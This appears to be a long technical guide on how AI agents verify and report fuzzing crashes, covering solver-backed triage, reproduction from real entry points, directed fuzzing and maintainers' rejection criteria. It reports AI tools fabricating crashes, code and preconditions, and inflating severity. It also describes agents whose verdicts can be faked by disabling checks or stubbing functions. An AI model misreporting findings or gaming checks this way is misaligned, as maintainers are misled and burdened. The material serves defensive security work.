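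If a check fails, the model tries to repair the harness. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only when the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the error. Otherwise the warning stays open, including when Eva times out.

The researchers compared this with systems in which a model makes the decision. One was BugLens, an earlier filter for such warnings. Another was Codex, which could read the whole kernel source. All of them used GPT-5.5 on the same 200 warnings:

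| System | Who decides | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | model | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT, with the final decision returned to the model | model | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT | Eva | 102 | 0 |

BugLens got more verdicts right than EVIDENT (76.5% compared with 71%) because it dismissed more false alarms. But this measure gives a missed bug the same weight as an extra warning. Giving the model Eva's results and the final decision didn't help either. The model missed 4 real bugs, and in 3 of these cases it made a mistake about how C handles integers. Version B depends on the same kind of detail, so an agent should leave such calculations to a solver or test them by running code.

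EVIDENT also kept all 40 real bugs with three other models, though it dismissed fewer false alarms (between 78 and 98). It may be less safe than it looks, because the researchers debugged the three checks on the same 200 warnings, using harnesses from a different model, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from one detector. A system that wrongly dismissed 1 in 14 real bugs would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 40.

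For each warning, EVIDENT costs about 50 cents in model fees, less than half as much as Codex, and takes about ten minutes of computing time. It also needs stand-ins for many kernel functions, and Li and colleagues tested it only on Android drivers. To use it on a fuzzing crash, an agent would have to supply the route from an entry point to the crash, which EVIDENT normally takes from the warning.

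### Whether a model should clear its own findings

Some people object to letting a language model judge a finding that may have come from the same model. In May 2026, someone posting for the company ROI AI claimed on the oss-security mailing list that agents can filter security reports easily and effectively. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) asked how a model is "supposed to recognize its own hallucinations" and replied that a filter could discard a genuine report, leaving the bug unfixed.

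Bachmeyer gives no data and is writing about maintainers who filter incoming reports. But an agent that dismisses its own crashes runs the same risk, and Codex and BugLens have both dismissed real bugs. A finished report can also bias whoever checks it, so *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) avoids simply asking a model to judge one. Its checking agent must trace the path from attacker-controlled input again, try a PoC where possible, and list any conditions it couldn't settle.

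The simplest safeguard is to require code evidence for each verdict. If an agent must name the file and line of the check that prevents a crash, it can't easily invent one, and a person can quickly look it up. But accurate evidence may still not be enough. In the FlatBuffers case, the verification step exists, but the agent ignored callers that don't use it.

Repeating the check takes little effort and exposes verdicts that depend on chance, but not mistakes that the model makes every time, such as overlooking a conversion between integer types.

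A different model may have different weaknesses. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system that fuzzes libraries. Its agent had accepted 20 false crashes as real bugs, and when another model, GLM-5.2, reviewed them, it correctly blamed the harness for 14. The paper doesn't report how GLM-5.2 judged the real bugs, so that model may simply have been more inclined to blame the harness. Different models also share many errors. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), six models judged the same 1,468 functions for vulnerabilities. All six flagged the same 103 safe functions and missed the same 37 real vulnerabilities, so a vote among them could not have corrected those errors.

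Models can judge PoCs well when they have the results of running the code. In the benchmark *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model decided whether other agents' PoCs had worked. It accepted 455, 451 of them correctly, and missed 13 valid ones. Grading by fixed rules produced about ten times as many errors. But the model only had to judge whether a PoC reproduced a known bug, which is easier than ruling out every route to a crash. The result supports letting an agent sort crashes it has reproduced from an entry point, but not letting it dismiss crashes from reading the code alone.

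The instructions should also tell the agent what to do when it's unsure. *FuzzingBrain V2* tells its checking agent, "When in doubt, let it through". The next step is an automatic attempt to write a PoC, so wrongly letting a crash through does little harm. *CKGFuzzer* counts unclear crashes as misuse of the library, which saves work for the people who read its reports but can hide real bugs. A better solution is to allow "uncertain" as an answer, as the prompt for rechecking findings in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) does. Uncertain crashes can then go to the reproduction stage without being reported as confirmed.

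Human review is the last safeguard. In *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), one agent reruns another's PoC and compares the result with the project's threat model, and then people decide whether to report it. The FuzzAgent team checked 128 candidate bugs by reproducing them themselves and removed 20 false ones, which they later gave to GLM-5.2. After feedback from maintainers, they excluded 6 more that had passed all of their checks. But human reviewers can also miss bugs. Before EVIDENT, both they and a model-based filter had overlooked the sound-driver bug because the check on the count looked sufficient.

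Reviewers also tend to see only the crashes that an agent accepts, so somebody should check a random sample of the dismissed ones. *CKGFuzzer* found no mistakes in its 10% sample, but that sample contained only about 17 crashes. Even if one dismissal in ten were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no mistakes about 17% of the time, compared with about 4% for a sample of 30.

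## Reproducing the crash from a real entry point

Reading the callers can show that a crash looks possible, but the strongest evidence is an input that triggers it through a real entry point. To process that input, the program runs every check between the entry point and the crash, including any the agent overlooked or misread. A maintainer can repeat the test in minutes without having to trust a model's reading of the code.

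The agent can stop once the program crashes, because an exploit wouldn't make the crash any more reachable.

### From the crash back to the input

The agent already has a direct call that crashes the function. From there, it takes six steps:

1. Take the argument values at the crash from the trace or a debugger, along with the crash condition.
2. Trace each value back through the callers to the input bytes that set it.
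3. Build an input that meets the crash condition and passes every check on the way.
4. Send it through the entry point of an unmodified default build.
5. Compare the stack trace with the one from the direct call.
6. As a control, run the same input on a version of the program that should handle it safely.

The agent may have to change the values from the direct call. No file can produce the n = 100 used in the PoC for `copy_name`, for example, so the agent has to look for another value above 64.

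The agent can find which bytes of the file set an argument by reading the code backwards from the function call. `read_record` copies the first four bytes of the file into `n` and passes the address of the fifth byte as `src`. Where the code is harder to follow, the agent can run the program on a valid file and stop at the function with a debugger, then change one byte of the file and run it again to see which argument changes.

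This works badly for compressed formats and those with checksums, because one altered byte often makes the program reject the whole file. A script can build a valid file instead. *SeedSmith* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model creates input files aimed at a chosen function. The model writes Python scripts that use existing image or document libraries, because models can't reliably produce correct headers and checksums as raw bytes. The system tests each file, returns the result to the model and allows up to ten rounds of corrections.

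Reproducing some crashes takes more than an input file. Muralee and colleagues write that Griller can't reliably produce a working input even after tracing a crash to `main`, partly because a program may read files, network connections and command-line arguments, and Griller would have to coordinate all of them. An agent should therefore save the complete command and any configuration along with the file.

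A default build here means the project's source code, compiled according to its own instructions. That build rarely includes a sanitizer, so the agent should run the input on it first, and then on a build where the sanitizer is the only addition. If only the sanitizer build fails, the kind of error determines whether the default build is affected too. An illegal read of one byte also happens in the default build, where it goes unnoticed. A deeply nested file that exhausts the stack under AddressSanitizer may be harmless in the default build, because AddressSanitizer makes each function use more stack space.

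### A file that crashes version B

A length of 65,600 is one of those that pass version B's limit check. The file needs four bytes for the length and 65,600 for the name, and this script writes it:

```python
import struct

n = 65600
with open("long.rec", "wb") as f:
    f.write(struct.pack("=I", n))     # length field, machine byte order
    f.write(b"A" * n)                 # payload
```

Suppose that the project's command-line tool, `recdump`, has no size limit of its own. It loads a file into memory, passes it to `read_record` with its true size and prints an error message if the function returns −1. The agent builds `recdump` from a clean copy of the source and runs it on the file:

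```
clang -g -fsanitize=address recdump.c record.c -o recdump
./recdump long.rec
```

With version B, AddressSanitizer stops the program with a report of this form:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 65600
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 copy_name    record.c:9
    #2 read_record  record.c:21
    #3 main         recdump.c:12
```

The direct call caused the same kind of error on the same line of `copy_name`. Its trace went straight from `copy_name` to the PoC's `main`, whereas this one passes through `read_record`, which the direct call skipped. Software that identifies crashes by their top three frames would treat the two crashes as different bugs, so the agent should compare only the frames from the top of the trace down to the function it called directly.

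The crash from the real entry point won't always occur on the same line as the original crash. According to *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating fuzzing, a program can crash some distance from the faulty code because damaged data spreads before anything visibly fails. If the lines differ, the agent has to check that the same bad value caused both crashes.

Version A serves as the control. `read_record` rejects the file at line 20, and `recdump` prints its error message. The two versions differ only in the conversion to 16 bits, so the conversion must be what lets the file through. If version A had crashed too, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in `recdump` overflowing a buffer of its own while loading the file. A few more files confirm that the programs work and that the test file is no larger than it has to be for this length:

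| Length field | File size in bytes | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | prints the name | prints the name |
| 100 | 104 | rejects it at line 20 | rejects it at line 20 |
| 65,600 | 65,603 | rejects it at line 19 | rejects it at line 19 |
| 65,600 | 65,604 | rejects it at line 20 | overflows at line 9 |

Real projects rarely come with a corrected copy for comparison, but the agent can make one by fixing the suspect check, or use a release from before the mistake appeared. If the input still crashes the corrected copy, either the correction missed the cause or the input triggers a different bug.

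### Set-ups that mislead

An agent that controls the build can make version A crash through `read_record` as well. This can happen by accident, for example if the agent removes a check while debugging and forgets to restore it. The table shows five ways it could happen in the record library:

| Change | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Build flags | The limit check is an assertion, and the agent compiles with an option that removes assertions. | The build command differs from the project's instructions. |
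| Disabled check | The agent comments out line 20 to see what lies beyond it. | `git diff` lists the edit, and a clean copy rejects the file. |
| Patched constant | The agent shrinks the name buffer to 16 bytes, so a legal 40-byte name overflows it. | AddressSanitizer's report gives the buffer's size as 16 bytes, but the original source has 64. |
| Stubbed function | The library verifies a checksum first, and the agent substitutes a function that always approves it. | A debugger finds the function in the agent's file instead of the library's. |
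| Custom application | The agent's own program passes a size of 1,000 for every file. | The `main` in the trace doesn't belong to the project. |

Build flags can hide a real crash or produce one that the released version doesn't have. If the project removes assertions from its released versions, the crash is real there, and anyone testing with assertions switched on would wrongly dismiss it. For fuzzing builds, libFuzzer's documentation suggests a macro, `FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION`, that projects can use to skip obstacles such as checksums, and OSS-Fuzz defines it in its standard build. A file that crashes such a build may fail a checksum in the version that people install and never reach the code that crashes.

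A stubbed function is easy to miss. The fake checksum function returns before `copy_name` crashes, so it doesn't appear in the stack trace. The agent has to look for it separately or rebuild the program without the files the agent added.

The project's tools, its example programs, or a well-known application that uses the library are better choices than a custom application. A custom one is sometimes unavoidable, since a library has no `main`. If the agent has to write one, the application should do only what the API contract requires. Li and colleagues check their generated harnesses by comparing each relevant number just after the harness sets it with the same number just before the real code starts. An agent can do a similar check by stopping the program at `read_record` and comparing the bytes in memory with those in the file. If they differ, the application has changed them.

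The best protection against all five is to have the agent hand over only the input and the command, and to run them on a build it can't modify. Edits to its own copy of the source then have no effect.

### Systems that turn a suspected flaw into an input

Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-Agent*, describe a system that examines functions one at a time but tests its findings on the whole program. A language model first writes each function's precondition, and a postcondition that must hold when the function returns. It starts at the entry points and works down, so that what the callers do determines the rules. If a function F has n callers and caller i guarantees the condition Pᵢ, the precondition of F is roughly

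$$P_F = P_1 \lor P_2 \lor \dots \lor P_n$$

which means that at least one caller's guarantee holds. The model then checks the function's code against these conditions. For `copy_name`, the model would have to notice that version B's `read_record` doesn't guarantee the limit of 64.

For each suspected bug, FM-Agent writes a test case for the complete program and runs it. After ten failed attempts, it marks the bug as unconfirmed and doesn't report it. One bug it found is in CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic developed with Claude Code. The function `from_keyword` decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects words that don't begin with one of 16 characters, which wrongly excludes `nullptr`. FM-Agent's test case is a four-line C program that uses `nullptr`, although the path from the compiler's entry point to the faulty function runs through seven functions. In a preliminary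 trial, Ding and colleagues explained ten such bugs to a model, and for each one it wrote a C program that triggered the bug.

Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, FM-Agent reported 522 new bugs in four systems written by coding agents: CCC, a machine-learning framework, an operating system and a database engine. The systems total 277,000 lines of code, and 339 of the bugs were in CCC. The analysis took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens.

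Few of these bugs are crashes. Ding and colleagues list 14 that make CCC crash or hang, but most of the others produce wrong results or poor error messages. To recognise a wrong result, FM-Agent compares the output with an established program's, such as GCC's for the compiler. Where no such program exists, it relies on conditions that the model wrote, and a mistake in them could make correct behaviour look like a bug. Ding and colleagues don't report that the systems' developers confirmed any of the bugs. They also don't say how many suspected bugs FM-Agent could not reproduce in any of its ten attempts, so their results don't show how often a flaw in a single function is reachable.

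*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman et al., 2026) provides better evidence on that question because its tests use known vulnerabilities. The system, PAGENT, receives the source code, the build instructions and the location of the flaw. A static analysis starts from `main` and any existing fuzzing harnesses and drops the functions that can't be reached from them. It then gives the agent an entry point, the chain of functions from there to the flaw, and a condition that the input must break, such as an index staying inside its buffer.

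The agent writes an input file and submits it to a separate test environment, which runs the program on it with a sanitizer. If nothing crashes, the agent learns how long the program ran, which harness handled the file and how much of each function was executed. In one case, the agent was targeting the disassembler for the TIC30 processor in GNU Binutils, but its files were starting the disassembler for another processor, TIC4X. The agent noticed this in the coverage data, changed the architecture number in the file and triggered the bug.

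Using DeepSeek V3.2, PAGENT produced crashing inputs for 130 of 203 vulnerabilities (64%) in ten C and C++ projects. An agent using GPT-5 did so for 56 (28%), even though it received a written description of each bug and the stack trace of a known crash. Without feedback from running the input files, PAGENT's total fell by about 42%. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may need less help.

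The 130 successes may include crashes from the wrong bug. Desai and colleagues counted any sanitizer crash as a success, and they compared a crash with the known bug by hand only if the program's exit code wasn't 1, the code that AddressSanitizer normally returns. PAGENT also found 32 inputs that still crash the program after the developers' fix. Some of these may expose incomplete fixes and others unrelated bugs. If all 32 are among the 130, only 98 of the successful inputs stop crashing after the fix. Testing the inputs on the fixed program is the control run from the procedure above, and anyone who repeats the experiment should also compare the stack traces.

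The crashes are more credible because the agent can submit only an input file, and that file goes through `main` or a harness. The agent therefore can't change the program under test, which matters because it is instructed not to give up until something crashes. If the entry point is a harness, though, the result depends on whether the harness keeps to the library's contract.

### Directed fuzzing as a check

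A directed fuzzer can search for the input without a language model. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) defines its goal as finding an input s for which

$$\text{Crashing}(s, b_{\text{target}}) = \text{true}$$

as quickly as possible, where b_target is a chosen place in the code. The fuzzer starts with sample files, changes them at random and prefers those whose execution comes closest to the target. It usually measures closeness on a map of the program's calls and branches. For a crash found by a direct call, the functions in its stack trace are natural targets. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of how to choose targets, earlier work found that this exposes crashes sooner than undirected fuzzing does.

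Directed fuzzing takes a lot of computing time and still misses many bugs. Zhu and colleagues tested several fuzzers on 23 known bugs, using ordinary sample files. Each fuzzer had ten 24-hour runs per bug on one processor core, a total of 240 core-hours per bug. AFLGo, an early directed fuzzer, never triggered 8 of the bugs. AFLRun, a newer directed fuzzer, missed 3, and AFL++, which isn't directed, missed 6. Muralee and colleagues reuse published results in which the directed fuzzer Beacon found 15 of 48 vulnerabilities and AFL++ found 16, with 24 hours per target.

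Zhu and colleagues describe two causes of failure. The first is an incomplete call graph. Competition organisers had planted a bug in the web server nginx, in a function that the program reaches only through function pointers. The call graph had missed those calls, and AFLRun didn't reach the function in 24 hours, although a web request with `-r` at the right place in one header triggers the bug.

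The other cause is that reaching the function doesn't always trigger the crash. In the image library OpenJPEG, the fuzzer AFLRun reached the right function, but the crash also required six conditions on the image's tiles to hold at once. AFLRun's measurements didn't distinguish files that met them from files that didn't.

Version B has the same problem, because files with lengths of 64 and 65,600 take the same path through `read_record`. If a fuzzer starts with a sample file of 65,604 bytes, only 65 of the 4.3 billion possible length values would cause the crash, so replacing the length field with random numbers would take about 66 million attempts on average. Real fuzzers may need fewer because, as *Orion* explains, they favour values at common boundaries, but an agent that has read the check needs only one attempt.

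For five of the 23 bugs, one of SeedSmith's files crashed the program before any fuzzing. When the files don't cause a crash, a fuzzer can use them as samples. On a second set of 115 bugs, AFL++ and AFLRun used these files to find 16 that neither found with ordinary samples. The agent's files should supplement the ordinary samples, not replace them. AFLRun triggered one PHP bug in about ten minutes with ordinary samples but failed to in 24 hours with SeedSmith's files alone.

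### What a failed attempt means

If the agent can't find a crashing input, the crash is less likely to be reachable, but how much less depends on how good the search was. Suppose the agent initially puts the probability that the crash is reachable at p, and its method finds an input with probability d whenever one exists. After a failed search, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{reachable} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

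If p is 50% and d is 64%, which is PAGENT's success rate, the result is about 26%. A method that finds 95% of such inputs would lower it to about 5%, and one that finds 10% would leave it at 47%. These figures are rough, since a success rate measured on ten projects may not hold for another.

Even a very long search can miss a real bug. Four fuzzers, each run ten times for 24 hours, failed to trigger PDF011, one of the 23 bugs that Zhu and colleagues tested. The runs took 960 core-hours in total. The fuzzers reached the faulty function within seconds but never met the conditions for the crash. A single file from SeedSmith triggered it without any fuzzing.

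An agent should therefore report what it tried, including the entry points, sample files, running time and maximum file size. The file size matters because LibFuzzer's default limit excludes every file that crashes version B. The agent should also report how far into the program the inputs got. *AFLGopher* (2025), which describes another directed fuzzer, measures the time to reach a location separately from the time to trigger the bug there. If no input reached `copy_name`, the search tested the earlier checks but hardly tested the overflow.

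In *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a language model writes harnesses for a symbolic execution engine. The search ends with either concrete test inputs or "inconclusive", and "unreachable" is the wrong label for an inconclusive result.

If the result is inconclusive, the agent can find the line that stops its inputs and check from the code whether that line rules out every value that would cause the crash. If it does, and no other caller bypasses it, that is much better evidence that the crash is unreachable than a thousand input files that failed to trigger it.

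## How maintainers judge and reject these reports

A file that crashes an unmodified program through a real entry point shows that the crash is reachable, but the project's maintainers still decide whether it is a vulnerability, and they have many other reports to read. By May 2026, curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, was receiving more than one security report a day. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that this was four to five times the 2024 rate.

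### The questions and their order

The rules that projects publish mostly amount to the questions below. They start with facts a maintainer can check by running something and end with judgements about harm.

| Question | Reason for rejection if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the reported behaviour occur in a version the project supports? | nobody can reproduce it, or the report invents code |
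| Is the flaw in project code that people use in production? | test code, an experimental feature, or the PoC's own code |
| Does the PoC use the public API as documented? | call to a private function, or API misuse |
| Can an attacker bring about everything the attack needs? | trusted input, or an earlier break-in |
| Could the set-up exist in a real installation? | unrealistic size, configuration or combination of options |
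| Does the behaviour differ from what the developers intended? | works as designed |
| Does the result harm security? | "just a bug" |

Two of the PoCs for the record library misuse the API, one by calling `copy_name` directly and the other by calling `read_record` with a false size. The Python program that puts a name from a file into a shell command has the flaw in its own code, the pattern Larson describes. None of the questions gives a reason to reject Version B's 65,604-byte file, provided that some program opens record files from strangers.

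A report can also fail because someone else sent it first. Linux creator Linus Torvalds blames AI tools for "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Different people run the same tools and find the same bugs.

### Whether the project's code behaves as reported

The most common error in AI-generated reports on the DNS server BIND is a false statement about what the code does, according to *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (2026) by the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which maintains BIND. One report rated an out-of-bounds read in two macros, `GETC16` and `GETC32`, as high severity, but nothing in BIND uses them. BIND does use similar macros, but all their callers check bounds.

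Another report claimed that adding two lengths could overflow an integer. One length is an 8-bit number and the other a 16-bit number, so their sum is at most 255 + 65,535 = 65,790, which easily fits in the variable that holds it. The concern would have been reasonable for a function that accepts any two integers. ISC's staff dismissed the report by checking the types, which an agent could also have done.

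Some reports accurately describe code that nobody runs in production. ISC has received reports about fixed keys in fuzzing harnesses and careless memory use in test clients. curl's vulnerability disclosure policy excludes test code, scripts that the normal installation leaves out, and experimental features that are off by default.

curl's maintainers consider only released versions secure, so they treat a flaw that exists only in the latest development code as an ordinary bug. They also close reports of low- or medium-severity flaws that affect only releases more than three years old. An agent that scans a fresh copy of the repository should therefore repeat its test on the latest release before calling a flaw a vulnerability.

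### Whether the caller kept the contract

Django, a Python web framework, has one of the clearest rules against bottom-up PoCs. A security issue isn't valid if it depends on calling Django's private functions directly in an unsafe way. The tested code must also "plausibly occur in a production-grade Django application", so even a PoC that uses only public functions fails if it calls them in a way no sensible developer would.

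Django's security team gets the same mistakes so often that it keeps stock replies on a public wiki page, *Security Team*. For private functions, the reply quotes the rule and explains that the problem affects only direct use of undocumented code. Other replies cover these cases:

- The PoC passes a visitor's text to a function without checking it. Django makes the website's developer responsible for that check.
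- The PoC puts a visitor's text into `RawSQL` or a similar feature, which exists to run whatever database command the developer writes. The documentation explains how to pass such text safely as a parameter.
- The PoC passes very long, unchecked text to a helper function such as `slugify`, which turns a title into part of a web address. The team considers such helpers unsuitable for raw user input.

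The policy illustrates the unchecked-text problem with a PoC that passes an email address from a web request straight to `send_mail`. The corrected version first checks the address with a Django form. Django's developers have put the trust boundary in front of `send_mail` and documented it in the policy, although a reporter could argue that a mail function should check its own arguments.

curl's maintainers reject reports that depend on using its API in an undocumented way, or in a way that the documentation warns against. Their wording is cautious. Such a problem is "probably" not a security issue, and a discussion about what the documentation means can still change their minds. This suits a C library, where, as the lcms format string showed, the rules are often incomplete.

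Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser. The threat model in its security policy treats incoming network data and the contents of files opened through the Node.js API as untrusted, and the operating system and the developer's own code as trusted. If a PoC is a script that passes a strange value to a Node.js function, the script counts as the developer's code and the value as trusted. For the value to count as untrusted, the reporter has to show it arriving in a network request or a file.

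### Whether the set-up could exist

A real attack also has to get past any servers in front of the software. Django's team ignores PoCs that need request headers or web addresses over 8 kilobytes, because the web servers that normally run in front of Django refuse such requests. The limit is 2.5 megabytes, Django's default, for the body of a request and 100 kilobytes for text displayed through its template language. The attack on version B needs at least 65,540 bytes, so Django's rule would exclude it if a website passed records to version B in a header. The same record in the body of a request would be well under the limit.

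The team sometimes supports such a rule with a measurement. Several people had reported that very long passwords could overload a server because Django sets no maximum length. The stock reply includes a short script that hashes a 2.5-megabyte password five times. The average time was 281 milliseconds, which the team considers harmless.

Another stock reply from the Django team explicitly rejects crashes. Some versions of Django don't put quotation marks around certain names in database queries and instead filter out dangerous characters. People keep proposing characters to add to the filter. The team wants an exploit that changes a query and still lets it run successfully, because a query that only crashes in the database or in Django gives the attacker nothing.

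ISC's example concerns a server feature for DNS over HTTPS. The report correctly stated that an attacker can open 50 streams before BIND's flood detection reacts. But an administrator has to switch the feature on, and BIND limits both the memory for each stream and the number of connections. ISC puts the worst case at about 6.5 megabytes per connection. A PoC that calls the stream-handling code directly would bypass those limits.

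The hardest reports to judge use only documented functions but combine them strangely. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that AI models try endless combinations of libcurl's options until something unexpected happens. Some of these combinations will never occur in a real application. Others fail every time, so a developer would notice at once. He now rejects more of these reports because the problems they describe harm no users. The documentation doesn't clearly forbid the combinations, so an agent can't predict from it alone whether a maintainer will accept the report. It can search for existing programs that use the combination and cite one in the report.

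### Preconditions that nobody explains

A report can describe real behaviour and still assume that the attacker has already won. defnull (2026), in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software developer's post, gives four examples that the developer received:

- A web application serves files from a public directory. If that directory contains a link to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, a visitor may be able to read the list.
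- A web framework lets developers add headers to its responses. If a developer puts untrusted text into a header, and the web server also passes on characters that the HTTP standard forbids, an attacker can inject headers.
- A server reads signed cookies with `cPickle`, a Python module that can run code contained in the data it loads. If the signing key leaks, an attacker can make a cookie that runs code on the server.
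- An internal function converts bytes to text without handling invalid bytes. The report calls this a denial-of-service flaw, but the PoC calls the function directly and doesn't show that any public function would pass it such bytes.

Only the last one is an unreachable crash. The other three attacks would work if their stated conditions held, so the maintainer has to ask who could make them hold. A visitor to a website normally can't create links in the server's directories, and someone who can create them probably has better ways to read the server's files. The header attack works only if two other parties make mistakes.

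The cookie report is harder to dismiss. A leaked key already lets an attacker forge cookies, but running code on the server is much worse, and keys do leak. defnull allows an exception for a bug that drastically increases the impact of another common bug. Such a bug should be fixed, usually through a public issue and without a CVE (an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). The cookie report may qualify, depending partly on whether loading signed data with `cPickle` is a bug or a design decision.

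defnull's checklist for handling such reports has three parts:

1. Ask for a PoC of the whole attack under realistic conditions, or for concrete examples of how the preconditions could arise by accident or through an attacker.
2. If the attack needs insecure settings or careless use, check whether the documentation is clear and the defaults are secure. An extra check in the code may be useful, but its absence isn't automatically a vulnerability.
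3. If the attack needs an earlier break-in, work out how much harm is left after subtracting what the break-in already allowed.

defnull finds that AI tools invent preconditions most often when somebody asks them to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. The four examples are a maintainer's selection and don't show how common the problem is, but Django's team and ISC describe similar reports. One stock reply from Django concerns an attack on password resets that works only if the website already lets an attacker choose a visitor's session identifier. A report to ISC claimed that an attacker could plant false DNS records, provided that the attacker could already forge the replies between two DNS servers.

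ISC's form for reporting security issues asks reporters to state the preconditions, the attacker's abilities and the impact separately. As a model, ISC reprints a completed form for a bug that let an attacker exhaust the processor of a BIND server by sending signed messages. According to the report, the server must hold a certain kind of key record and the attacker must know the record's name, but the signature can be invalid. The server normally answered 70,000 queries a second, and 1,000 attack messages a second cut that to 10,000. Each condition is one that an outsider can meet or an ordinary administrator might set up, and ISC issued a CVE for the bug.

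### Whether the harm counts

The same crash can be a vulnerability in one project and an ordinary bug in another. If a malicious server can crash curl through a null pointer read, curl's maintainers probably won't treat it as a security problem. They reason that such a server could already cause trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data, and that applications should be able to survive a crash. An agent could therefore fuzz curl with malformed server replies, follow every rule of the API, and find a reachable crash that the maintainers still classify as an ordinary bug.

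ISC treats the exhaustion of a DNS server as a vulnerability because the server exists to answer strangers' queries. Django's team normally ranks denial of service as low severity but can raise it to moderate. For Node.js, an attack counts as a vulnerability only if it uses far more of the server's resources than of the attacker's and restarting processes in the normal way wouldn't deal with it.

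curl's list of exclusions also covers small memory leaks, loops that use the whole processor but eventually end, and any attack that requires tricking a user into running a command. Most entries give a reason. An attacker who can persuade someone to run a particular curl command could persuade them to run a far more destructive one instead. With the reason in hand, a reader can apply the rule to cases that the list doesn't mention.

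Some severity decisions depend on the work they create outside the project. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg estimates that curl's library runs in about thirty billion places and argues that every CVE creates work for security teams around the world. His team therefore has a category called "lower than LOW", for flaws so unlikely to matter that the team fixes them without a CVE. A reporter may reasonably disagree with where the team draws this line, because the work a CVE creates doesn't affect an attacker's chances of success.

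### Scanners that apply the policy themselves

An agent can read these rules before it reports anything. In May 2026, one developer ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl and found that they had read curl's policy file and used it to demote their own findings. One scanner found that curl processes the parts of a web form recursively with no depth limit. It wrote a 150,000-line configuration file that caused a stack overflow under AddressSanitizer. It filed the result as a quality bug, because an attacker would have to get the user to run curl with that file. It also demoted a small memory leak, which the policy excludes.

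The developer saw less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy. But those were different projects, and curl is unusually well tested. The developer didn't scan curl with the policy file removed, give any counts, or have curl's maintainers check the demoted findings. The trial shows that current scanners can apply a project's exclusions to a specific crash and give the right reason, but not how many false reports a policy prevents or whether a scanner sometimes demotes a real vulnerability.

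Django's policy now has a section addressed to AI tools, which must name themselves, describe their role and point out anything in the report that might break the rules. They must also end the report with a paragraph on the meaning of life according to Monty Python and on whether P = NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The policy doesn't explain this request, but a person who read the report before sending it would surely notice the paragraph.

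### How the reports to curl changed

curl's reports show how quickly the problem has shifted. In September 2025, Stenberg's weekly email mentioned two reports with "reproducible code" that didn't use curl at all. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a talk in October 2026, takes apart an older report of this kind. The function it named didn't exist, and the debugger session, the register contents and the crash were all made up.

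By January 2026, some reports to curl described real bugs, but none of the twenty submitted since the start of the year was a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). curl stopped paying rewards at the end of that month. In April, Stenberg said that the invented reports had disappeared and good ones had replaced them, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* (2026). He credited better tools more than any change at HackerOne, the platform that receives curl's reports. The end of the rewards may also have helped.

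Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* (2026) gives Stenberg's figures from about the same time. Maintainers had confirmed 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities and classed another 30% as plain bugs. More than half were in neither group, even though invented reports were gone. Some were probably duplicates, and Stenberg's email of April 11 mentions several that turned out to be about unclear documentation.

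In separate batches of findings during 2026, the share of vulnerabilities ranged from none to one in five:

| Month | Batch | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | bug bounty submissions since the start of the year | 20 | 0 |
| April | reports received in one week | 7 | 1 |
| May | scan with Anthropic's Mythos model | 5 | 1 |
| June | one week's work by an engineer at Trail of Bits | 22 | 1 |
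| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

The June row isn't quite comparable, because Stenberg's email of June 12 describes the 22 findings as issues of varying severity, so the engineer may not have presented all of them as vulnerabilities. The Mythos report did call its five findings "confirmed", but in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that three of them were shortcomings that curl's API documentation already describes, and a fourth was just a bug. According to the report's note on methods, "confirmed" meant that the model had rechecked each candidate by reading the source code.

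The November batch is the most informative because curl's maintainers gave a verdict on every finding from OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects that sign up for it. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 5 vulnerabilities (11%), 36 plain bugs (80%), 3 findings that weren't bugs, and 1 that was completely wrong. That last report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The scanner had rated 44 findings as low severity and one as medium, and all five vulnerabilities are low severity.

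Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, but the scanner labeled far too many of them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg puts the share of plain bugs among ordinary reports from earlier in the year at about 43%. The project had recently raised its requirements for low severity, which explains part of the difference. Some of the 36 might have received a CVE a year before.

In the October slides, he sums up AI as "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". In *ignore the slop* (2026), he objects to calling such reports "slop" because they are usually correct, though much too long, and says that ignoring them would leave users exposed. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May.

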